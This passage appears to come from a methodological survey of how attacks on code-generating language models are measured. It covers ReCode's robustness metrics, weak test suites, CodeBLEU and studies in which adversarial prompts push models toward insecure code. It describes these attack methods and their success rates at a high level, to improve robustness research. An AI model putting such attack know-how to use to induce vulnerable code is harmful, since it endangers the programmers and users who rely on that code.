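An attacker who can try several changed prompts succeeds if the model fails on any one of them. ReCode, the robustness benchmark from Wang and colleagues, makes $s$ changed versions of each prompt and counts the model as robust on a problem only if it succeeds on all of them. Robust pass, written $\text{RP}_s\text{@}k$, applies this rule to pass@k. The model writes $n$ programs for each changed prompt. The first programs from all $s$ prompts form one group, the second programs form another, and so on. Robust pass uses the pass@k formula, but $c$ is now the number of these $n$ groups in which every program passes.

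Robust drop compares this score with the score on the original prompts:

$$\text{RD}_s\text{@}k = \frac{\text{pass@}k - \text{RP}_s\text{@}k}{\text{pass@}k}.$$

Robust relative counts flips in both directions. For one program per prompt, Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a dissertation that reprints the ReCode study, gives it as

$$\text{RR}_s\text{@}1 = \frac{RC_s^{[-]} + RC_s^{[+]}}{N},$$

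where $N$ is the number of problems. $RC_s^{[-]}$ counts problems that pass with the original prompt and fail with at least one changed prompt. $RC_s^{[+]}$ counts problems that fail with the original prompt and pass with at least one changed prompt.

Here are five invented problems, each with five changed prompts and one program per prompt, so $N = 5$, $s = 5$ and $n = k = 1$.

| Problem | Original prompt | Changed prompts that pass | Passes all five? | Flip |
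|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | 5 of 5 | Yes | None |
| B | Pass | 4 of 5 | No | Pass to fail |
| C | Pass | 0 of 5 | No | Pass to fail |
| D | Fail | 5 of 5 | Yes | Fail to pass |
| E | Fail | 0 of 5 | No | None |

The model solves A, B and C with the original prompts, and A and D with every changed prompt. Three problems flip. The scores are

$$\text{pass@}1 = \frac{3}{5} = 0.6, \qquad \text{RP}_5\text{@}1 = \frac{2}{5} = 0.4,$$

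$$\text{RD}_5\text{@}1 = \frac{0.6 - 0.4}{0.6} = 33.3\%, \qquad \text{RR}_5\text{@}1 = \frac{2 + 1}{5} = 60\%.$$

None of these is the attack success rate (ASR). The attack broke two of the three eligible problems, so the ASR is 66.7% for an attacker who can try all five prompts. Robust drop is half as high because the gain on D cancels one of the losses. Robust relative counts that gain as damage, and its denominator includes problems that the model never solved.

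Robust pass and robust drop also count B and C the same, although B fails on one changed prompt and C fails on all five. An attacker with one random try on an eligible problem would succeed in 6 of 15 cases, or 40%.

A metric can also use different standards for gains and losses. If just one of E's changed prompts had passed, robust relative would rise to 80%, but robust pass and robust drop would stay the same.

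Robust drop and robust relative can both fall outside the range of 0 to 1 that Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025) gave for them in *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, which replicated ReCode with newer models. Robust drop is negative when more problems pass on every changed prompt than pass on the original. Robust relative can exceed 1 if $k$ is above 1, because ReCode then adds separate probabilities for losses and gains. If one of two programs for a problem flips to fail and the other flips to pass, robust relative at $k = 2$ is 2 for that problem.

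### ReCode's changes and their meaning

Wang and colleagues used ten kinds of change to the docstring, the text that describes the task, and six kinds each for function names, code syntax and code layout. Each kind of change produces five versions of a prompt. For syntax and layout changes, the prompt includes the first half of a correct solution, and the model has to complete it. This makes the task easier, so these changes need their own baseline. CodeGen-16B solved 30.5% of HumanEval problems from the description alone and 54.9% when it also had half the solution.

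Because the changes are random, a directed search might find more failures.

Five annotators compared 150 changed prompts with their originals to check that the changes preserved meaning. For 90% of the pairs, at least three of the five rated the meaning as "exactly preserved".

That is a good result for a single prompt, but robust pass requires the model to succeed on every version. If each of the ten kinds of docstring change had an independent 10% chance of altering the meaning, about 65% of problems ($1 - 0.9^{10}$) would have at least one altered prompt. The model may still solve some of these, since the prompt's examples and function name also describe the task, but some failures will come from damaged instructions. One synonym replacement changed a request for words "at least 4 characters long in a string" to words that "equal at least 4 character long in a chain".

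Prompts changed by other tools need a separate check that their meaning is the same. Liu and colleagues manually reviewed 381 changed prompts in their 2025 replication. ReCode's changes generally kept the meaning, but those from OpenAttack, a toolkit for attacking language models, sometimes did not. One OpenAttack method replaced the letter "e" with a Cyrillic letter that looks the same.

### What ReCode found in 2022

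ReCode's results are now mainly of historical interest because the models it tested (CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J) are several generations old. The table gives averages over nine of these models on HumanEval and on MBPP, a larger set of basic Python problems.

| What changes | Robust drop, HumanEval | Robust drop, MBPP | Robust relative, HumanEval | Robust relative, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 60.67% | 75.31% | 19.72% | 36.92% |
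| Function name | 41.61% | 46.59% | 12.06% | 21.01% |
| Syntax | 72.58% | 93.40% | 33.88% | 47.86% |
| Layout | 43.30% | 45.73% | 22.70% | 24.60% |

These drops are large partly because the rule is strict. A model counts as robust to docstring changes only if it succeeds on all five versions of all ten kinds of change, which can mean up to 50 prompts, and a chance failure on any of them counts against it. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of versions from one to ten, the drop grew before starting to level off. They recommend five versions as a compromise between cost and coverage.

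The three measures can disagree about which model is most robust. For docstring changes on HumanEval, each picks a different winner:

| Model | pass@1 | Robust pass | Robust drop | Robust relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-16B | 0.305 | **0.128** | 58.00% | 35.37% |
| CodeGen-2B | 0.232 | 0.122 | **47.37%** | 20.73% |
| GPT-J | 0.122 | 0.037 | 70.00% | **10.98%** |

GPT-J has the fewest flips partly because it solves so few problems on the original prompts. However fragile it is, it can lose at most 12.2% of all problems. CodeGen-16B produces the most working programs under changed prompts, partly because it is also the strongest model on the original prompts. Neither result shows which model is hardest to attack.

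The published numbers allow a rough estimate of the attack success rate (ASR). On the 164 HumanEval problems, CodeGen-16B solved 50 with the original prompts and 21 with every changed prompt, and robust relative implies 58 flips in either direction. At least 29 problems therefore went from pass to fail. Any further loss must be offset by a problem that went from failing to passing on every changed prompt. Those gains also count among the 58 flips, so there were at most 43 losses. The ASR is therefore between 58% (29 of 50) and 86% (43 of 50), and at least 15 problems that originally failed passed with some changed prompt. Reporting losses and gains separately would have made this calculation unnecessary.

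### Passing three prompts out of five

Rabbi and colleagues extended ReCode to Java, C++ and JavaScript and used a much larger set of tests. They tested six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, all small by current standards. They reported results under a strict rule, which requires a model to succeed on all five changed versions of a prompt, as in ReCode, and a partial rule, which requires only three.

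The table compares the rules for the two strongest models. "Drop" is robust drop and "flips" is robust relative.

| Model, language and change | Original pass rate | Drop, all five | Drop, three of five | Flips, all five | Flips, three of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, Java, docstring | 0.55 | 52% | 14% | 33% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, C++, layout | 0.63 | 19% | 0% | 15% | 9% |
| Magicoder, Java, function name | 0.63 | 19% | 1% | 13% | 9% |
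| Magicoder, JavaScript, function name | 0.51 | 24% | −3% | 17% | 12% |

For Qwen2.5-Coder on Java docstrings, most of the drop disappears under the partial rule, because the model often failed on only one or two of the five versions of a problem. An attacker who can keep trying would still break those problems, so the strict rule suits attacks better. The partial rule is more useful for estimating how much ordinary typos and rewordings matter, which is what Rabbi and colleagues wanted to study.

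The drop for C++ was 0% even though about 9% of problems flipped, because the gains offset the losses. The drop would also have been 0% if the model had solved exactly the same problems before and after. Rabbi and colleagues describe robust relative as a "relative performance drop", which is misleading because it would be above zero even if every flip were a gain.

Some of the flips may also be random. The paper describes the decoding as greedy but gives a temperature of 0.2, which leaves some randomness in the output.

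### One rule, two ways to combine the results

The strict results from the two studies aren't comparable, because ReCode requires success on every kind of change in a category, while the category scores in Rabbi and colleagues match the average of the scores for each kind.

The difference is largest for syntax changes. Magicoder solved 86% of the Java problems when the prompt contained half of an unchanged solution. For each kind of change, the table shows the share of problems it solved on all five versions.

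| Syntax change | Share solved on all five versions |
|---|---|
| Insert code that never runs | 0.04 |
| Swap the two sides of a comparison | 0.64 |
| Rename a variable to a name suggested by CodeBERT | 0.66 |
| Rename a variable to random characters | 0.68 |
| Swap `for` and `while` loops | 0.68 |
| Rename a variable to `VAR_0` | 0.70 |
| Category score | 0.57 |

The category score of 0.57 gives a robust drop of 34%. Under ReCode's rule, a model that fails on the inserted code fails the whole category, so the category score could be at most 0.04 and the drop would be at least 95%.

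This also affects how to read ReCode's conclusion that models are most sensitive to syntax changes. A single very damaging kind of change is enough to cause a large drop for the category. In the multi-language study, inserted code had a far larger effect than any other syntax change, and it may also account for much of the drop in ReCode's syntax results. A score for each kind of change is more informative than either way of combining them.

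### Average pass rates

A third approach drops the worst-case rule and compares average pass rates. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) do this in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*. They calculate relative degradation the same way as for BLEU, with pass@1 as the score.

In the five-problem example, 14 of the 25 changed prompts pass, so pass@1 falls from 0.6 to 0.56 and the relative degradation is only 6.7%. The same results have now produced six quite different numbers:

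| Measure | Result for the five problems | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pass to fail, five tries | 66.7% | How many of the five prompts fail; any gains |
| Robust relative | 60% | Whether a flip was a loss or a gain |
| Pass to fail, one random try | 40% | Whether failures are spread out or concentrated in a few problems |
| Robust drop, all five | 33.3% | Losses offset by gains; how many prompts fail |
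| Relative degradation of average pass@1 | 6.7% | Losses offset by gains; which problems fail |
| Robust drop, three of five | 0% | Losses offset by gains; problems with one or two failures |

Liu and colleagues used relative degradation to test whether training on altered prompts makes models more robust. They fine-tuned five small models, one of them at two levels of numerical precision, on either ordinary or altered prompts. The table shows the six versions' average results on HumanEval, where the altered prompts mixed typos, word replacements and reworded sentences.

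| Training | pass@1, original | pass@1, changed | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 26.1% | 6.2% | 78.2% |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary prompts | 30.9% | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| Fine-tuning on altered prompts | 29.9% | 26.8% | 8.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from fine-tuning of any kind. Training on altered prompts reduces the degradation by a further 4.6 percentage points but raises the pass rate on altered prompts by only half a point. The rest of the apparent gain comes from a lower pass rate on the original prompts. For StarCoderBase-1B, training on altered prompts lowered the degradation from 15.96% to 12.38%, even though the model solved slightly fewer altered prompts than after ordinary fine-tuning (17.7% against 17.9%). Someone who expects altered prompts would have no reason to prefer the version with the lower degradation.

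Negative degradation values cause another problem. After training on altered prompts, CodeGen-2B solved 14.2% of the original prompts and 14.7% of the changed ones, a degradation of −3.52%. Liu and colleagues call this weak robustness because they want the value to be close to zero in either direction. By that standard, CodeGen-2B did well, since only one other fine-tuned version was closer to zero. Its negative value also lowers the reported average, which would be 9.4% instead of 8.2% if deviations in both directions counted as instability.

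Gains and losses can also cancel out in relative degradation. Rabbi and colleagues avoid this by counting them separately when they test a defense in which Magicoder repairs altered docstrings before writing the code. For C++, they report that the repair turned an average of 6.4% of cases from fail to pass, but that 4.3% newly failed. The net gain of about two points alone would suggest that the repair had little effect, good or bad, even though it broke some working programs.

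### Different code can still be correct

Some researchers count how often the generated code changes at all. The 2023 study of GitHub Copilot by Mastropaolo and colleagues shows how far this can be from the number of failures. Copilot's code changed for 408 of the 892 methods, and the test results divide all 892 as follows:

| | Paraphrase passes | Paraphrase fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Original passes** | 98 | 14 |
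| **Original fails** | 24 | 756 |

Paraphrasing changed the generated code for 408 methods, but only 38 of them went from pass to fail or from fail to pass. The other 370 had the same test result both times. Only 98 methods passed both times, so at least 272 of the 370 failed both times, and the paraphrase couldn't have broken them.

With one changed prompt per problem, the different measures give these results for the same data:

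| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Changed code | 408 / 892 | 45.7% |
| Pass to fail | 14 / 112 | 12.5% |
| Robust relative | (14 + 24) / 892 | 4.3% |
| Robust drop | (112 − 122) / 112 | −8.9% |

The share of changed code shows whether similar requests produce similar code, which a programmer may want, and researchers can measure it without tests. But it is a poor substitute for a count of broken programs. Of the 408 methods for which Copilot changed its code, only 14 (3.4%) went from working to failing.

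## What do the tests and code metrics miss?

A count of programs that go from passing to failing is only as reliable as the tests used. Benchmarks usually have a handful of tests per problem, so a wrong program may pass all of them.

### Wrong programs that pass

One HumanEval problem asks for the common elements of two lists, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT wrote a program that sorts the elements correctly but then converts them to a set, which doesn't preserve their order. The elements happened to come out in order on the original test inputs, but they come out unsorted when both lists are `[6, 8, 1]`.

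Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, exposed this error with EvalPlus, a tool that adds tests to existing benchmarks. For each problem, EvalPlus gives ChatGPT the reference solution and prompts it for difficult inputs, about 30 in all. It then generates up to 1,000 more by making small changes to these, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. After discarding inputs the problem doesn't allow, it runs the reference solution and the model's program on the rest and compares the results. EvalPlus raised the average number of tests per HumanEval problem from 9.6 to 764.1.

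The table converts some of the published pass rates into numbers of programs, out of 164, with one program per problem.

| Model | Pass the original tests | Pass the extended tests | Share of passing programs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 145 | 125 | 13.8% |
| ChatGPT | 120 | 104 | 13.3% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 120 | 106 | 11.7% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 117 | 110 | 6.0% |
| CodeGen-16B | 54 | 44 | 18.5% |
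| InCoder-6.7B | 26 | 20 | 23.1% |

The last column matters most for attack research because a study that used the original tests would treat all of these programs as correct before the attack, even though up to 23% were incorrect. The effect on rankings is smaller, with WizardCoder-CodeLlama moving ahead of ChatGPT by only two problems.

Choosing the right tests matters more than having hundreds of them. Liu and colleagues also built a small set of about 16 tests per problem, partly by keeping tests that had exposed wrong programs from other models. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on this set, close to its 76.2% on the full set. It scored 86.0% on a set of about 11 tests per problem, chosen only to run the same branches of the reference solution as the full set. That is not far below its 88.4% on the original tests. An attack study should probably include wrong programs from attacked models when choosing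 tests, because those models may make different mistakes.

Tests can also reject correct programs. *AutoCode* (2025), which generates programming-contest problems and their tests, therefore reports both the share of wrong solutions that the tests accept and the share of correct solutions that they reject. In HumanEval, 18 of the reference solutions had defects. One of them, a date validator, rejects 31 December 1999 because of missing brackets. Tests generated from that solution would fail a correct program, and if that program came from an attacked prompt, the study would wrongly count the attack as a success. Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference solutions before using them.

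Newer benchmarks have similar problems. On *OJBench* (2025), a set of contest problems, every model scored lower as the number of tests grew, including reasoning models such as o4-mini. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix reported issues in real software projects, but it normally runs only some of each project's tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that running all the developers' tests lowered the share of solved issues by 4.5 percentage points on average. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes tests that never run the changed code from tests that run it but check too little. To fix the second problem, it generates plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests that reject them.

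Faults that depend on timing are even harder to catch, because a program can work on one run and fail on the next with the same input. *CONCUR* (2026) checks multithreaded Java programs with a model checker, which explores different orders in which the threads can take their steps. The researchers read 115 of the programs that passed and still found nine that were wrong.

### How stronger tests change the success rate

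Weak tests distort an attack success rate in two ways, and the common-elements problem can illustrate both. Suppose the clean program is correct and the attacked program has the set error. Both programs pass the original tests, so the attack counts as a failure. The extended tests expose the error, so under them the same attack counts as a success.

Now suppose the clean program already has the set error and the attacked program always returns an empty list. The clean program passes the original tests and the attacked one fails, so the attack counts as a success. Under the extended tests, the clean program also fails, so the example is no longer eligible and the attack no longer counts as a success.

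Over a whole benchmark, let $N$ be the number of eligible examples under the original tests and $K$ the number of successes. Stronger tests that include the original ones remove $r$ examples whose clean program was wrong, $s$ of which had counted as successes. They also expose $h$ hidden failures among the examples that remain. The new rate is

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{strong}} = \frac{K - s + h}{N - r},$$

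which is higher than $K/N$ exactly when

$$h > s - r\,\frac{K}{N}.$$

The right-hand side is the number of successes among the removed examples beyond what the average rate would predict. Here are two invented cases that start from the same result:

| | Original tests | Stronger tests, case A | Stronger tests, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean programs found to be wrong ($r$) | – | 10 | 20 |
| Successes removed with them ($s$) | – | 2 | 12 |
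| Hidden failures exposed ($h$) | – | 12 | 2 |
| Eligible examples | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Successes | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Attack success rate | 25% | 42.9% | 16.7% |

In Case A, the attack causes subtle errors. Case B could arise if the attack mostly affects problems that were difficult for the model, where its clean program was already slightly wrong. The rate can also rise even without hidden failures, if the removed examples had resisted the attack.

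The EvalPlus experiments didn't include attacks, so it isn't clear which case is more common. But they show how uncertain a low success rate can be. If an attack broke 15 of the 145 GPT-4 programs that passed the original tests, its success rate would be 10.3%. If all 15 were among the 20 programs that were already wrong, the rate under the extended tests could be as low as 0%. If none were, it would be at least 12% (15 of 125).

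The problem is probably worse on MBPP, which ReCode also used, because it has only three tests per problem. *CodeScore* (2023) compared the share of the original tests that each program passed with the share it passed in a much larger set. The rank correlation between the two shares was only 0.41 to 0.70 on three benchmarks.

### CodeBLEU, for code that nobody could run

Researchers have often evaluated attacks on code translation and code repair without tests. The usual translation data consists of 11,800 pairs of Java and C# methods, taken from four open-source projects and matched by file and method name. To run one of these methods, a researcher would need the rest of the project, its libraries and a test for that method. The repair data, which pairs buggy Java functions with their fixed versions, has the same problem.

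Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, proposed a score that needs only the output and a reference program. They considered running the code impractical because each language needs its own setup and enough computing power. CodeBLEU is a weighted sum of four parts:

$$\text{CodeBLEU} = w_1 B + w_2 K + w_3 S + w_4 D.$$

Here $B$ is ordinary BLEU, $K$ is a match score that gives keywords more weight, $S$ compares syntax and $D$ compares data flow. The four weights are usually 0.25 each. The table has a description of each part and its values for two examples from the paper. The first program lacks a closing brace and uses a variable before declaring it, so it won't compile. The second is correct and differs from its reference only in the name of a local variable.

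| Part | What it measures | Broken program | Correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Shared sequences of one to four tokens | 75.43 | 75.71 |
| Weighted match | Shared single tokens, with keywords such as `int` counting five times as much as others | 74.91 | 76.46 |
| Syntax match | Share of the reference's syntax subtrees found in the output, ignoring names | 61.90 | 100 |
| Data-flow match | Share of the reference's links between variables (which value comes from which) found in the output | 66.67 | 100 |
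| CodeBLEU | Average of the four | 69.73 | 88.04 |

(A caption in the paper gives 83.97 for the correct program, but the worked calculation gives 88.04.)

CodeBLEU ranks the two programs in the right order, and by a wider margin than BLEU does, but it is much weaker as a success criterion. If an attack changed a perfect output into the broken program, the score would fall by about 30%, so the attack would not count as successful under a rule that requires the score to fall by half.

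Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) use that rule in *Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization for Contextual Adversarial Example Generation*, with BLEU or CodeBLEU as the score. Their tasks include Java-to-C# translation. Their "attack success rate" is a share of the changed programs that the attack generated, not of the original programs. Jha and Reddy's CodeAttack also relies on CodeBLEU for translation and repair.

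Some serious errors can't halve the score. In another example from Ren and colleagues, a function that should return the mean of an array returns the wrong variable, but its BLEU is 95.47 and its syntax match is 100. Almost all of the penalty has to come from the data-flow match, which can lower the total by at most 25 points with equal weights. Ren and colleagues recommend raising the syntax and data-flow weights to 0.4 each, which would raise that limit to only 40 points.

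CodeBLEU has a further problem with code repair. A fix often changes only a few tokens, so a model that returned the buggy function unchanged would probably score well. The three repair systems in the same paper averaged 81 to 84 on CodeBLEU, yet programmers rated their output between 1.4 and 2.0 on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5. An attack could therefore stop a model from fixing bugs while barely lowering its CodeBLEU.

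Code translation can sometimes be evaluated with tests. *Leveraging Automated Unit Tests for Unsupervised Code Translation* (2021) used unit tests for a few hundred functions from a programming website, on the grounds that overlap scores usually correlate poorly with correctness.

### Does CodeBLEU agree with people and with tests?

In the original evaluation of CodeBLEU, its correlation with programmers' ratings was 0.97 to 0.98 on three tasks, but each figure was based on the average scores of only three or four systems. Plain BLEU reached 0.92 to 0.97 on the same data. For repair, the share of outputs identical to the reference had an even higher correlation, at 0.999.

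Like the earlier study of summaries, *Out of the BLEU* added synthetic systems so that it could compare more systems. Programmers rated the helpfulness of each piece of generated code from 0 to 4. The table shows how often comparing two models by each score gave a different result from comparing them by the programmers' ratings, either because the models ranked differently or because only one of the comparisons showed a significant difference.

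| Score | Short Python answers (CoNaLa) | Python classes for game cards (Hearthstone) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 17.95% | 45.1% |
| CodeBLEU | 16.53% | 62.5% |
| chrF | 8.49% | 28.3% |

When CodeBLEU and human raters disagreed on the Hearthstone game cards, the raters had nearly always seen a difference that the score didn't show. The same happened with three of the real models on CoNaLa. On a scale of 0 to 100, people rated them 26.7, 35.2 and 40.1, while their CodeBLEU scores were 33.0, 34.1 and 34.3. This suggests that CodeBLEU could miss damage from an attack that programmers would notice. The study recommends a difference of at least five points on CoNaLa, and at least two on Hearthstone, before claiming that one model is better.

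These are comparisons of averages, whereas a success criterion has to judge single programs. *CodeScore* measured how well several scores predict the share of tests that an individual program passes. The rank correlations are low:

| Score | APPS-Eval | MBPP-Eval | HE-Eval (from HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

CodeBLEU is the better of the two, but neither can replace tests. *Improving ChatGPT Prompt for Code Generation* (2023) manually checked 100 programs that ChatGPT wrote from descriptions and found that only 31 behaved like the reference code. It also noted that a high CodeBLEU score did not guarantee matching behavior.

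Even average CodeBLEU scores can be misleading. In *CONCUR*, which used only the syntax and data-flow parts of CodeBLEU, zephyr:7b solved 3.5% of the problems and scored 0.53, while codestral:22b solved 40% and scored 0.47. An attack that changed codestral:22b's outputs into zephyr:7b's would have raised the score while eliminating more than 90% of the working programs.

Some evidence supports overlap scores. *NoFunEval* (2024) found that DiffBLEU, an overlap score for edits, had a correlation of 0.978 with test results across models on a bug-fixing benchmark. Scoring only the edit makes sense for repair because unchanged code doesn't inflate the result. But this is again a correlation between model averages, so it doesn't establish that DiffBLEU can be used to judge a single attack.

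*Out of the BLEU* also points out that a program can fail its tests and still be nearly right. For a request to remove `None` values from a dictionary, one of its examples has little wrong beyond an extra bracket, while another returns a list of all the values. Both fail, but a programmer could easily repair the first. Once tests have shown that an attack did damage, an overlap score might help describe how much.

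### When the attacker wants code that works

When an attack tries to make a model write insecure code, passing the functional tests is part of success, because a programmer is more likely to keep a vulnerable program if it works. For these attacks, the ordinary pass-to-fail criterion wrongly counts a harmless crash as a success and a working program with a security hole as a failure.

Let $F(p)$ be 1 if program $p$ does its job, and $V(p)$ be 1 if it contains a vulnerability. If the clean program worked and was secure, the attack has to achieve

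$$F(f(x')) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad V(f(x')) = 1.$$

Researchers often measure only $V$, using static analyzers, which search code for dangerous patterns without running it. Suppose that an attack produces these 100 programs and the analyzer makes no mistakes:

| | Works | Doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as insecure | 12 | 28 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 40 |

Counting flagged code gives a success rate of 40%, but only 12% of the programs are both functional and insecure. Someone testing a defense on the same outputs could report that 60% were secure, although only 20% were both secure and functional. Weak functional tests would inflate the 12% figure by counting some broken programs as working.

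Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues found a gap of this kind in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (January 2026). They changed the comments and descriptions in prompts to attack three methods meant to make models write secure code. One method, PromSec, repeatedly repairs the code and revises the prompt until an analyzer finds no more weaknesses or PromSec reaches a limit. The table compares PromSec's results with and without one of the attacks, which rephrased the instructions informally. The last three rows come from unit tests that check both function and security.

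| PromSec's output | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rated secure by CodeQL, a static analyzer | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| Works and is secure | 13.3% | 4.8% |
| Runs but fails a functional or security check | 26.7% | 19.3% |
| Doesn't work | 60.0% | 76.0% |

CodeQL flagged only 0.4% of the attacked output, so at least 75.6% of the output didn't work even though CodeQL rated it secure. In one case from the study, PromSec's program treated a request object as a dictionary and crashed when the tests ran it. CodeQL, a second analyzer and GPT-4o all rated the program secure.

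Whether the attack succeeded depends on which row is used to judge it. CodeQL flagged less code than before, so by that count the attack achieved nothing. The share of secure, working programs fell by almost two thirds, which looks like a clear success. But the share of working, insecure programs in the third row also fell, so the attack seems to have broken programs more than it made working ones vulnerable. Testing function and security separately would settle which effect was larger.

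The exact figures are uncertain. Tessa and colleagues also report that 15.2% of PromSec's attacked output passed every analyzer and the unit tests, which can't be right if only 4.8% passed the unit tests. They generated only one output per prompt for PromSec, so some of the change may be random.

Missing output can also distort these rates. For SafeCoder, a fine-tuned model, the same attack lowered the share of expected outputs that CodeQL rated secure from 64.8% to 37.3%. Most of that fall happened because SafeCoder returned no code for more than half of them, and the study still counts those cases in the denominator. The share that CodeQL flagged hardly changed (8.7% before and 8.4% after), but flagged code rose from about 12% to 18% of the code that SafeCoder did write.

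Tessa and colleagues define the attacker's goal as insecure code "whether functional or non-functional". This definition is suitable for testing a provider's promise never to write insecure code. It also covers cases where a programmer fixes a crash but leaves the vulnerability in place. But getting a working, vulnerable program past a programmer is a different goal, and one success rate can't measure both.

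*Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* (Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan, June 2026) measured only whether the output was vulnerable. The average rate of vulnerable output rose from 3.5% with neutral prompts to 37.4% with adversarial ones. Three analyzers and a set of pattern checks labeled the code, and people reviewed a 15% sample. The study reports no functional tests, so it is unknown how many of the vulnerable programs worked.

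The averages also weight the four models equally, although the two older open models had 1,000 trials each and GPT-4 had 300. Weighting by the planned number of trials gives a rise from about 5% to 31%, or roughly sixfold instead of the reported 10.7-fold. These figures are approximate because the study's tables are not fully consistent. For GPT-4, one table lists an adversarial rate of 40.0%, but the rates for the three kinds of adversarial prompt average 33.3%.

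Some of the prompts explicitly ask for an insecure method, so they aren't meaning-preserving, and a model that complies is following its instructions. These direct requests succeeded 55.0% of the time on average, compared with 31.4% for insecure example code, 17.5% for subtler hints, and 3.0% for neutral prompts. The results for example code and subtler hints are better evidence of a weakness in the models, though all four models date from 2024 or earlier.

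## Would the model have failed without the attack?

In the study by Del Orbe and colleagues, neutral prompts produced vulnerable code 3.0% of the time with no attack. Any attack success rate can include failures like these, which come either from examples the model always gets wrong or from chance variation between runs.

### Which examples belong in the denominator

Suppose a researcher attacks 100 examples. The model fails on 30 of them both before and after the attack. The attack causes it to fail on 21 of the other 70.

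| What the researcher counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New failures, as a share of examples that passed before | 21 / 70 | 30% |
| New failures, as a share of all examples | 21 / 100 | 21% |
| All failures after the attack, as a share of all examples | 51 / 100 | 51% |

The first row is the attack success rate over eligible examples. The second row makes a weak model look robust, and the third makes it look vulnerable, since even an attack that did nothing would score 30% there.

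Real results can differ even more. When Strike was used to attack CodeBERT's vulnerability predictions, Duan and colleagues counted only the functions that CodeBERT had classified correctly, which were 1,742 (905 vulnerable and 837 harmless) out of 2,732. Strike changed the label on 98.88% of these, or 63% of all the functions. If the 990 functions that CodeBERT had already misclassified also count as successes, the figure is 99.3%.

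The eligible functions also differ between models. CodeGPT classified 1,782 functions correctly and CodeT5 1,738, and CodeT5's may not all be among CodeGPT's. To compare the models fairly, a researcher could also report the success rate on the functions that all three models got right.

Summaries have no fixed standard of correctness, and Duan and colleagues' requirement of a clean BLEU-4 above 0 is a rough substitute for one. Without smoothing, a summary meets this requirement only if it shares a four-word phrase with the reference, so the requirement can admit a poor summary and exclude a correct paraphrase.

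Du and colleagues skip instances that the model "classified incorrectly", but they don't explain what this means for a summary. If they kept summaries that already scored 0, those counted as successes for every attack, even one that had no effect. One of their results suggests that they kept few of them. StyleTransfer tried up to 500 rewrites of each program, so it would almost certainly have been counted as successful on any summary that started at 0. Its success rate on CodeGPT was only 6.71%, so at most about 7% of the included summaries can have started at 0. Without smoothing, the share among all of CodeGPT's summaries was probably much higher.

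### How often an unchanged prompt fails

For generated programs, a problem is normally eligible if the model's program passes the tests once. Suppose a model solves a problem in 80% of runs. The researcher runs the original prompt, the program passes, and the problem becomes eligible. If the researcher then sends the same prompt again, the new program has a 20% chance of failing, so an "attack" that changes nothing has a 20% success rate on such problems.

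To extend this to a whole benchmark, let $p_i$ be the probability that the model solves problem $i$ on any one run. The problem becomes eligible with probability $p_i$, and a second run then fails with probability $1 - p_i$. The expected success rate without an attack is approximately

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{no attack}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i (1 - p_i)}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

Problems that the model always or never solves add nothing to the numerator of the no-attack rate. If a model always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest, its no-attack rate is 0%. If it instead solves each problem 80% of the time, the rate is 20%, although the average pass rate is 80% in both cases.

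Chance does more damage to worst-case measures such as robust pass, which requires the model to succeed on every changed prompt. Suppose the model passes with a probability of 0.9 on the original prompt and, independently, on each of five changed prompts. It passes all five with a probability of $0.9^5 = 0.59$. The apparent relative drop is

$$\frac{0.9 - 0.9^5}{0.9} = 1 - 0.9^4 = 34\%,$$

even though none of the changes had any effect. The table gives the same calculations for other pass probabilities.

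| Chance of passing on each run | One rerun fails | At least one of five reruns fails | Apparent relative drop with five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| 95% | 5% | 22.6% | 18.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 41.0% | 34.4% |
| 80% | 20% | 67.2% | 59.0% |

Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, measured how much the model's output varies. They sent each of 829 programming problems to GPT-3.5 five times, with temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, at its default of 1. On 39.63% of the HumanEval problems, at least one of the five programs passed every test and at least one passed none.

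This is enough to calculate a minimum no-attack success rate. On each of those problems, between one and four of the five programs passed, so in a random pair, the first passes and the second fails at least 20% of the time. A pass would therefore change to a fail on at least 7.9% of all HumanEval problems (0.3963 × 0.2). The programs passed 63% of the tests on average, so at most 63% of them passed every test. Dividing 7.9% by 63% gives a no-attack success rate of at least about 12.6%.

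By comparison, when Mastropaolo and colleagues gave Copilot hand-written paraphrases of the original descriptions, it failed on 12.5% of the methods it had previously generated correctly. The model and tasks were different, so chance may explain less of this figure, but measuring how much would require running the original descriptions repeatedly.

Ouyang and colleagues also found that on 47.56% of the HumanEval problems, the five programs did not all give the same output on any test. This figure overstates how much the programs differ, because a single program that crashes on every test can cause this result. On average, two of the five programs gave the same output on 67% of the tests.

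Ouyang and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers on code generation with language models and found that only 21.1% took this variation into account.

### Why greedy decoding doesn't remove the problem

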